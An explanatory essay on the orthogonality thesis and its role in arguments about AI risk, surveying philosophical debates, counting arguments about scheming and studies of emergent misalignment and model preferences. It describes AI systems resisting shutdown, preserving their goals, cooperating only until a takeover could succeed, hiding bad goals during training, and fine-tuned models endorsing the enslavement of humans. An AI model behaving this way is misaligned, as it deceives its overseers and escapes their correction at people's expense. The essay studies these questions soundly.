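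Taylor also argues that intelligence and preferences are not entirely independent, because a more intelligent agent is less likely to have inconsistent preferences. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. Responding to a similar argument about inconsistent beliefs, Bostrom says that they do little harm unless someone is there to exploit them. Consistency also rules out only badly organised goals, and "make as many paperclips as possible" is a consistent goal.

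Another of Taylor's arguments is that beliefs and goals can be hard to tell apart. Imagine two shopkeepers who must stock either ice cream, which sells only on hot days, or soup, which sells only on cold ones:

| | Chance of a hot day | Value of selling ice cream | Value of selling soup | Expected value of ice cream | Expected value of soup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First shopkeeper | 1/2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
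| Second shopkeeper | 2/3 | 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Both shopkeepers stock ice cream, and someone who saw only that choice could not tell whether a shopkeeper expected hot weather or especially liked selling ice cream. Taylor infers that if beliefs change with intelligence, goals probably do too, but considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency. It does seem weak, because keeping a weather diary could correct a shopkeeper's wrong forecast without affecting what they like to sell. The letter-writing planner also kept its probabilities separate from its utility function, whatever an observer might have inferred from its letters.

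Logical induction is a better example of something between a belief and a goal. It is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among computer programs. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so different versions of the algorithm may settle on different probabilities for them. These probabilities still change as the algorithm makes them consistent with its other probabilities. Taylor suspects that the goals of advanced minds behave similarly, and that no part of such a mind would be completely unaffected by thinking. The analogy doesn't prove this, since a designer could still try to build a mind that kept its utility function fixed.

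Taylor also offers suggestive evidence from people. Those who have thought a lot about certain ethical puzzles are more likely to accept some surprising conclusions, such as that most people are much too cautious about bets. But people who enjoy this kind of reasoning may have been unusual to begin with. Human brains also do not seem to have separate parts for beliefs and values, though Taylor acknowledges that this does not rule out orthogonality for superintelligences.

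These arguments mostly count against the claim of no extra difficulty, and so against the assumption that strange goals are as likely as any others. Taylor also has some doubts about the weaker claim, because very inconsistent preferences would limit an agent's intelligence and some goals may not fit any realistic picture of the world. These look like further exceptions of the kind that "more or less" allows for. None of this rules out a superintelligence with a simple, consistent and alien goal. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Wei Dai adds that making AI share human values seems as important as ever, unless all mature superintelligences would end up with the same values.

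### Values as a guide to what is relevant

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that values were part of intelligence from the beginning. An animal can't learn that a berry is poisonous by dying from it, so evolution gave animals a dislike of bitter tastes that makes them spit the berry out. Heylighen calls such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection. Even a single cell has a membrane that lets in food and keeps out toxins. Humans have a huge number of these mechanisms, and they often conflict, as when a hungry person on a diet sees a cake. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency makes people more adaptable.

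He also argues that any intelligence would need values. A chess game has about 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves at each, which makes 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. No computer could examine them all, and the real world is far more complicated than chess. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore almost everything, and it uses its values to pick out what is relevant. Heylighen concludes that an agent with a rigid utility function, separate from its knowledge, would face a search too large for any physical computer.

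Chess is an awkward example for this argument, because chess programs beat every human player while pursuing the single goal of winning. They serve this goal by using rules of thumb or learned judgements to pick out promising positions, rather than examining every possible game. Heylighen would say that such shortcuts work only in a narrow domain, and that a general intelligence needs a much richer set of values. But he counts any systematic preference as a value, and a paperclip maximiser could learn to follow steel prices and ignore birdsong without caring about steel for its own sake. The need for a sense of relevance therefore does not show that an agent's final goals must be varied or humane.

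Heylighen makes a similar argument about large language models, which learn to predict text that people have written. He says they pick up human values along with human knowledge. So a model that had to design a paperclip factory would, he argues, never suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because that would be too implausible as a continuation of the text. Yet he also says that developers need to train models to refuse requests for bombs or blackmail notes. A model can evidently know how to carry out such requests without reliably having the values that would stop it.

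Heylighen accepts that intelligence and values could logically be independent. His argument about computation challenges whether this is physically possible, and his claims about evolution and language models are mainly about which minds are likely to exist. The computational argument works only against an agent that tries to check every option, and such an agent would fail just as badly if its goal were to make people happy.

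## What the thesis contributes to arguments about AI risk

The best-known argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity begins with the orthogonality thesis, but most of it is about other things. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A highly intelligent agent need not have good goals.
2. Most goals would give such an agent reasons to gain resources and to stop people from interfering with it.
3. People may well build a superintelligence, and it would be able to act on those reasons even if people tried to stop it.
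4. Good goals are hard to instil, so a superintelligence would quite probably have some other goal.
5. The danger is therefore serious.

The orthogonality thesis supplies only step 1. Bostrom argues separately for step 2, instrumental convergence. Step 3 is a forecast about technology and step 4 is a claim about engineering, so both need evidence that an argument about possible minds can't provide. The size of the danger depends heavily on step 4, because if developers could reliably give an AI any goal they liked, the main worry would be which goals they chose. But step 4 would matter much less without step 1, because if every superintelligence worked out what was right and did it, it would correct its developers' mistakes.

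### Why a machine that calculates pi would want resources

At the end of the 2012 paper, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares about nothing except calculating the decimals of pi. This sounds harmless. The instrumental convergence thesis implies otherwise, because it holds that certain instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five, and the pi machine would have a use for all of them:

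- Survival: the machine need not value its own existence, but it can't calculate any more digits once someone has switched it off.
- Keeping its goal: if it came to care about something else, it would probably stop calculating.
- Greater intelligence: it might discover a faster method.
- Better technology: faster chips and cheaper energy mean more digits.
- Resources: there are always more digits to calculate, so it could use any amount of matter and energy to build and run computers.

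People are relevant to this machine's goal because they might switch the machine off or change the goal, and because, as Bostrom adds in a footnote, "they certainly constitute physical resources".

A more modest goal might not reduce the risk much. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there were 32 and that each met the specification, and then check again. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the agent would carry on if it had nothing better to do. An agent that cared only about its home planet could also use resources from other star systems to defend it. Getting those resources would take very little effort, since the agent would need to launch only one successful probe that could copy itself.

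The pi machine might still behave well for years. Suppose it can either cooperate with its owners, calculating 10^15 digits before they retire it, or try to seize the world's computers. If it succeeds, it will calculate 10^20 digits, and if it fails, its owners will switch it off before it calculates any. With a one-in-a-million chance of success, the attempt would yield 10^14 digits on average, fewer than it gets by cooperating, so it cooperates. If its chance rises to one in a thousand, the attempt would yield 10^17 digits on average, so it attacks, even though its goal hasn't changed. Bostrom concludes that relying on an AI's instrumental reasons for cooperating is dangerous, because they can disappear when its situation changes.

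The exact goal affects when the machine would attack. A machine that valued the square root of the number of digits would cooperate if its chance of success were one in a thousand, because it would value success only about 316 times as much as cooperation. It would attack once that chance rose above about one in 316.

Bostrom thinks the reasons for unlimited expansion are clearest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and says that strategic considerations nobody fully understands complicate the other cases. Some agents would also have little use for resources, such as one whose goal is to switch itself off as soon as possible. Others could want resources for good ends, as a machine with the goal of curing malaria would want money and computers. Wanting resources becomes a problem when the agent's goal gives people no weight, and the orthogonality thesis allows such goals.

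### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon object that the argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. Their version has two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept the orthogonality thesis only if "intelligence" means merely instrumental intelligence, and the claim about superintelligence only if it means general intelligence, which can question its goals.

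They then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because an agent that far exceeds people in every mental ability should be at least as good at noticing that a goal is pointless.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be dangerous. Programs that play chess and Go are already superhuman in this sense, and they threaten nobody because they deal only with the board. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would win more often if it had more electricity, or if its opponents were dead. To think of this, the computer would have to step outside its "frame", the set of things it treats as relevant. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a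 general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine able to widen its frame like the general should also be able to ask whether winning at chess matters.

They illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved version of AlphaGo. Believers in the risk argument expect it to have thoughts such as these:

- I cannot win at Go if someone turns me off.
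- I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose.
- Killing all humans would improve my chances of winning.

But they do not seem to expect it to conclude any of these:

- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.
- Stabbing the human would hurt them, so I should avoid it, other things being equal.
- Some things are more important than my winning at Go.

Müller and Cannon call the line between the two lists arbitrary.

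Müller and Cannon consider two further ways to rescue the argument for existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for a machine to discover by reflecting. They reply that people who warn about AI have not stated or defended this assumption. The second is that the machine might see that its goal was bad but lack any motivation to change it. They reply that this would need its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. The latter point seems wrong, because an agent that recognises its goal as bad and pursues it anyway is an example of what the thesis says is possible. Müller and Cannon conclude that there is as yet no sound argument for existential risk from AI. They accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do great damage, and that they may have made a mistake.

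Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He struggles to think of any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal, so he sees no reason to treat general intelligence as different. He argues that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and sometimes would, but would usually judge the goal by that goal's own standard and keep it. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't broaden its view and see that preserving ecosystems was better. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper standard.

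Häggström also distinguishes two ways in which a thought can be "accessible" to a machine. The machine may be able to consider the thought, or it may be able to conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence could consider anything a person can, but it would not conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. He argues that "killing all humans has negative utility" is also false for a machine that cares only about Go, if the killings don't change how many games it wins.

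This works for the word "utility", which a machine can define by its own goal, but less well for the thought about stabbing. The machine would know that stabbing hurts people, and the dispute is about whether it would also accept that it *should* avoid hurting them. That leads back to whether moral truths exist and any intelligent agent would discover and obey them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, but he grants that it would defeat most of his reasoning. He also admits that his answer to Lindenfors is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal like making paperclips.

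Even so, Häggström has the stronger argument, because there is a principled reason to separate the two lists. A machine whose only goal is to win at Go can widen its frame by considering what else affects how many games it wins. The off switch, the bank and the opponent's health can all affect that number, but whether promises are valuable for their own sake does not. Similarly, the general in Müller and Cannon's example abandons the battle to win the war, but never questions whether the war is worth winning.

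The remaining objection is about real machines. Whatever makes a mind broadly capable may also tend to loosen its goals. People are the only broadly intelligent agents that Müller and Cannon can point to, and people do sometimes revise their deepest goals. Häggström discusses an intermediate possibility, suggested to him by Armstrong, in which a superintelligence's goal changes over time and settles at one of several end points. Designers then couldn't choose any goal they liked, but they could try to start the machine close enough to a good end point for it to settle there.

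Häggström ends by pointing out that a risk is a nonzero probability, and that uncertainty about moral realism can't reduce the probability of catastrophe to zero. This is true but proves very little, since one chance in a trillion is also above zero. Häggström says he doesn't mean a tiny probability, and puts the risk over the next hundred years at around 10%. But his reasons for that figure are in a book he wrote about AI, not in the two premises. The two premises alone show that a superintelligence could be hostile to human interests, but not how likely that is.

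### From possible to likely

*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* accuses some people who worry about AI of a "motte and bailey", which means defending a modest claim when challenged and relying on a bolder one otherwise. The modest claim is that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, and the bolder claim is that it would probably have a bad goal.

A counting argument is one way to get from the claim that an AI could have bad goals to the claim that it probably will. Far more possible goals would be bad for people than good for them, so unless something steers an AI towards the good ones, it will probably end up with a bad one. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about a lottery draw can still be confident that a given ticket will lose.

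Belrose and Pope attack a version of this argument that concerns scheming in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training to hide its real goal, so that it can gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed in a report on scheming that an AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training honestly, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still do well. In that sense there are more possible schemers, so training might seem likely to produce one.

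Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, more than 10^430,000,000 rules would give the right answer to all 992 problems, and almost all of those rules give wrong answers to most of the others. If training picked one of them at random, the network would almost certainly be useless on new problems, but it learned to add numbers it had never seen.

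Networks can represent the bad rules, though a defender might suspect otherwise. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks that did well on their training data and badly on everything else. Some of these networks did about as well as a coin toss on new examples, even though they were close to a network found by ordinary training that scored 98.5%. Ordinary training somehow avoids the bad networks, although there are a great many of them.

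They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should treat all possible outcomes as equally likely without a reason to favour any of them. The answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Someone who divides tomorrow's weather into "snow" and "no snow" gets a 50% chance of snow, even in the Sahara. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives a famous geometrical example, Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, so that its corners touch the edge, and then draw a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means:

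- 1/3 if one picks both ends of the line at random on the edge of the circle
- 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius
- 1/4 if one picks the midpoint of the line at random inside the circle

None of these is the correct answer until someone says how the line is chosen. Likewise, the chance that an AI has a bad goal depends on how training produces goals:

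P(bad goal) = sum over bad goals of P(goal, given the training)

Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals and only one is good. If training made them all equally likely, the chance of a bad goal would be 99.9%. If training instead made the good goal 9,000 times as likely as each bad one, the chance would be about 10%, even though the number of possible goals is the same.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that AI systems will have a separate component for a goal, which the argument from counting goals seems to require. They expect training to produce a collection of habits for different situations, which people may or may not describe as a goal. They conclude that the chance of scheming emerging by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their argument does not justify so low a number, because showing that one reason for expecting schemers is bad does not show that training avoids them.

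### How defenders of the counting argument reply

In the online discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, defenders of the counting argument say that one should count the network settings that produce each rule or goal, rather than count every rule or goal equally. More settings produce a simple rule than a complex one. In a memory of 30 bits, for example, a rule that takes 10 bits to write down leaves 20 bits free, so 2^20 settings, or about a million, produce it. A rule that takes 25 bits leaves five free, so only 32 settings produce it. Counting this way predicts that a network will learn addition, because addition is much simpler than almost any other rule that fits the training problems.

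This answers the parody, but the argument then relies less on counting. A critic in the discussion replies that if some possibilities are much more probable than others, nobody can conclude in advance that the result will be bad just because most possibilities are bad. Defenders answer that bad goals are still more probable under any reasonable weighting they can think of, since human-friendly goals are complicated. The critic asks why the same reasoning doesn't rule out speech synthesis, or assistants that follow instructions in languages their instruction training did not cover. These also depend on networks generalising in ways that people want.

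The most interesting reply is that a bad goal could lead to good behavior in training in a way that a bad rule for addition could not. A network with a bad rule for addition cannot detect which problems are in the training set, so it cannot behave well only on those. A sufficiently capable AI that understood its situation might do well in training *because* it had a bad goal and wanted to survive until it could act on it. If so, good results in training would not distinguish good goals from bad ones. The defender who makes this point accepts that the counting argument provides negligible evidence unless there are other reasons to think this kind of scheming is a realistic possibility. The defender also accepts that schemers are slightly less likely because deception takes extra computation, since the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its lies.

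*Counting arguments in AI safety* accepts that counting possibilities gives some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers actually train systems. Of the possible genomes that could produce something as clever as a mouse, a vanishingly small proportion would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly because they are useful. Nobody knows whether it is as easy to set up a process that reliably produces AI that doesn't kill people.

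AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* suggests another reason for caution about counting possible goals. It says that most of them don't fall into any familiar category, but that it is hard to explain plausibly how an AI would acquire any particular one. Familiar goals, such as obeying instructions, getting high scores or gaining power, are few, but it is easy to see how training could produce each one.

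Counting possible goals is therefore a fair answer to someone who assumes that an AI will have good goals but doesn't explain what would produce them. It is a poor basis for a confident prediction, because an AI's goals depend on the process that produces them.

### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue for step 4 in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

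They don't rest this on orthogonality alone. *Orthogonality*, a page of the book's online supplement, uses the thesis to answer the intuition that it would be stupid for a superintelligence to pursue something boring. The argument is much the same as in Yudkowsky's story about aliens who pay for paperclips, but with tiny titanium cubes instead. The page adds that the thesis implies nothing about how difficult it would be to give an AI a particular goal.

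The argument that good goals are hard to instil is separate from the orthogonality thesis. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an AI trained to paint a barn red may not end up caring about red barns. It might like bright colours, smooth movements of its arm, or approving looks from its owner, and most likely a mixture of these. All of these preferences lead to a red barn in training, but they could make a much more intelligent machine behave very differently in a different environment. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they predict that the machine would pursue something weird and that human extinction would be a side effect.

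Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce. When sperm banks gave men the chance to have hundreds of children, men did not rush to donate. The pair also ran an online poll about an imaginary offer. For one dollar, a million of next year's babies would each carry one of the buyer's chromosomes, which is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. Nearly half of the more than 1,500 respondents turned it down. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll very seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

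*IABIED Book Review* (2026) summarises the book's case as a narrow target and poor aim, meaning that human values are a tiny part of the space of goals and current training is too imprecise to hit them. The first claim is a counting argument, and it matters only if training is imprecise, since precise training could hit even a small target. Much of the case therefore depends on how well training controls an AI's goals.

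### Critics who accept that strange goals are possible

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the analogy with evolution misrepresents training. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing that the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts all of a network's internal settings directly. They think this is more like the way a person learns. They say a child raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too. The difference between genes and network settings weakens the analogy with evolution. But the child also has human instincts, such as a wish for approval, and an AI might learn the same lesson without acquiring the same motives.

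Barnett and colleagues also parody the claim that most goals compatible with friendly behaviour would be disastrous. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and one could say that most possible reasons for sharing cookies are not generous. Nobody worries about this without specific evidence against the coworker. The parody shows again that counting possible motives doesn't give their probabilities. But people trust the coworker because they know a lot about what humans are like, and they know much less about what AI is like.

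They also disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether developers could learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that methods for controlling a superintelligence must work the first time, because nobody will be able to correct one that is powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AI systems, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. Developers could observe problems during this period and fix them. That is a good reason for hope if the problems appear early. The pi machine, however, would cooperate for as long as its chances of success were poor.

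The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a former head of research at Yudkowsky's organisation, accepts the thesis as a claim about what is possible but thinks it has little bearing on what will happen. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), he agrees that "in theory" an arbitrarily intelligent mind could have an arbitrarily stupid value system, and that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. But he argues that people won't pick a mind at random and will instead build "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

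This directly challenges step 4 but not step 1. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree that developers will try to instil human values but say that trying is not enough. Goertzel's evidence that the attempt will succeed is rather thin. He says that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that people can influence the behaviour of language models through training. But mammals feed and protect their young, which could explain their compassion without reference to their intelligence. Influencing a model's behaviour also falls short of controlling its goals. Goertzel accepts that nobody can be certain AI won't cause human extinction, but he objects to concluding from this that extinction is nearly certain.

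Carlsmith, whose counting argument Belrose and Pope attacked, suggests a different response to the argument for AI risk in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He thinks the worry about alien motives is serious for an AI that pursues long-term results as hard as it can. Even human-like motives with small flaws could be disastrous in such a system. But developers don't have to build one, and he is less worried about AI of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. An AI that did not pursue long-term results of its own would have much less reason to seize resources, so strange motives would be less dangerous. This would weaken step 2 rather than step 4, provided that developers can make useful AI of this kind and that competitors don't build AI that does pursue long-term results.

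## What trained AI models show about ability and values

Experiments can partly answer how well training controls an AI's goals, and researchers have run many on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One highly capable model with a bad final goal would show that high ability and bad goals can occur together, at least at that level of ability. To show that they are likely to occur together, researchers would need to find a trend across many models and some reason to think that ability causes it. If more capable models behave better, for example, that may be because their developers worked harder on their behaviour.

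Most of these studies measure alignment, which here means how far a model behaves as its developers intend and avoids harm. Inferring a model's final goals from this behavior requires a further step.

### Training on insecure code

A small amount of training on bad code can change a model's answers on subjects that have nothing to do with code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on new examples. These were 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests, as one would expect.

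Betley and colleagues also asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second AI model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and anything below 30 counted as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in the same way, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

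Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intention the examples seem to reveal matters more than the code itself. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on number sequences that often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Those models also gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions resembled the training examples.

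The effect varies between models, though. One of the journal's referees noted in the *Peer Review File* that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less on a further set of questions chosen in advance.

### Whether the models stayed capable

If fine-tuning only damaged the model, its bad answers would reveal little about values in a capable mind. Betley and colleagues discarded incoherent answers, which helps rule this out, but the text of their article gives no scores for general ability before and after fine-tuning. Later studies report such scores.

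Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested the results on 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. They report each change as a share of the largest change possible:

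shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model whose rate of bad answers rises from 20% to 60% has a shift of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

They also tested science knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. In six of the eight models, the average score stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original. Llama-3.3-70B is the most useful case because it had the second-largest shift, 0.31, but lost only 1.7 points. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift, 0.57, but lost 6.7 points, so damage may explain some of its bad answers. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much but had a shift of only 0.22, which suggests that damage is not the whole explanation.

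Two other studies had similar results. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), training on examples of a malicious character left two models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, almost unchanged. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that a model trained to contradict its own beliefs became misaligned. Its MMLU score stayed within about a point of the original, but it became somewhat worse at following instructions.

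So the knowledge that exams measure mostly survives fine-tuning, but other abilities may not survive as well. Domingues and colleagues found that all eight models gave fewer coherent answers after fine-tuning, and in Llama-3.3-70B the share fell by 11 percentage points. They scored only the coherent answers for bad behaviour, so incoherence does not directly inflate the shifts in behaviour, but it does suggest that fine-tuning changed more than the models' values.

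Researchers disagree about whether more capable models are more susceptible to emergent misalignment. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports almost no effect in the small GPT-4o-mini, and suggests that inferring the malicious intent behind a set of examples takes fairly advanced reasoning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of the effect. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. In their study, training on the insecure code that started this research produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, averaged over the eight models, although it did increase discrimination. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside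 a network), whereas the two affected families in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* had more than 200 billion, so the studies may not conflict. None of them suggests that greater capability protects a model from bad training.

### Traits that arrive together

These experiments give the orthogonality thesis some support. The fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B knew about as much as the original but behaved much worse, which is hard to explain if knowledge by itself produces good conduct.

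But they also suggest that values don't vary freely. After GPT-4o was trained to write insecure code, it also praised Nazis, which nobody had trained it to do. Betley and colleagues say that the different kinds of bad behaviour seem to be "interlinked". They cite research that found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model, a pattern of activity that training on insecure code strengthens and unrelated questions then activate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules to see whether a model could learn one narrow task equally well without the broader effects, but found no strong examples of this.

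Learning the narrow task does not always make a model broadly misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models learn the task first, and that stopping training early usually avoids the misalignment while keeping more than 90% of the performance on the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work. The bad traits also appear in different combinations. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the shift in at least one kind of behaviour differed by more than 0.20. In the original experiments, a model trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while a model trained to grant such requests did not show the broader misalignment.

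The bundles also link some values to other values, whereas the thesis is about how values relate to intelligence. If writing insecure code and admiring tyrants went together in weak and strong models alike, that wouldn't show that intelligence favours one goal over another. This link would count against the thesis only if it made some goals impossible for a capable mind. It seems not to, since a model can learn to write insecure code without the other traits if the training examples request the code for an innocent reason.

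The evidence is harder to reconcile with the separate claim that developers can choose an AI's goals freely. It also bears on the counting argument, because it suggests that training does not select at random from all possible goals. The misaligned answers resemble those of villains from history and fiction, and no one has reported that this training produced a model with the goal of making paperclips. If bad traits occur together in familiar human combinations, good ones may too, which would make human-like values easier to instill than their share of all possible goals suggests.

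Good conduct may slightly reduce a model's ability. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added more text about well-behaved AI to a model's early training, and its average score on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The strong form of the thesis holds that no goal makes an agent less capable than any other goal would. This result is weak evidence against that claim, since the drop may come from the change in training text rather than from the model's values.

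### From conduct to final goals

It is much less clear whether any of these models has a bad final goal, and the referees for *Nature* disagreed about it. One thought that some answers showed hatred of people as a "terminal" value, because they expressed pleasure in human suffering without presenting it as a means to anything else. Another objected that the paper treated models too much like people, when they might just be responding to cues in the text, and noted that the supposed evil character appeared in only a minority of conversations.

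The second referee has the better case. An agent that wanted above all to harm people would have little reason to give acceptable answers 80% of the time unless it was hiding its aim, and an agent hiding its aim would be unlikely to say that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues also got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies formatted like Python code, and a final goal would probably not depend on formatting. They describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed".

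More generally, many final goals can produce the same behaviour, as with the parent and the cellist who both file a tax return. A questionnaire does not put a model in circumstances where such goals would lead to different behaviour. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret, because an agent with a bad goal may cooperate for as long as cooperating serves that goal, as the machine that calculates pi did.

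A language model may also have no final goal. It first learns to continue text, and it can continue a tyrant's speech or a nurse's, depending on the context. If it has no final goal, it is neither an example of the orthogonality thesis nor a counterexample.

### Coherent preferences

One way to look for something closer to a goal is to test whether a model's choices are consistent with each other. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

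They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers, and chose the values that best fitted the model's choices:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a free lunch has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If no set of utilities predicts the choices well, the model does not have coherent preferences.

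More capable models had more coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. Choosing by coin toss would make a quarter of the sets circular, but fewer than 1% were circular in the largest models. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. In answer to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

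Some of the preferences were unpleasant. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's. But larger models generally disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion. They also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument about goal preservation.

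More capable models had more similar utilities, which is the finding most relevant to the orthogonality thesis. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from much the same text. That seems likelier than the alternative, that intelligence leads to particular values, because valuing lives by nationality does not seem like a conclusion a mind would reach through intelligence alone. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train equally capable models on very different text and see whether their preferences still converged.

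The study relies mostly on stated preferences. A model that chooses consistently between "A" and "B" has a stable ranking of outcomes, but it may not act to bring about the outcomes it ranks higher. Even on the open questions, the models only had to name a choice, and up to two-fifths of their answers were not the option with the highest utility.

### Wrong goals or a hot mess

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so that a single goal describes them less well. In a survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. However, the survey measured impressions, and people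 may see a large company as less coherent than an ant simply because the company does more things.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, tested the idea on AI models by splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers the same question many times:

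| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 12 and 16 equally often | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 6 and 14 equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

A machine that competently pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first row, and a hot mess would resemble the last.

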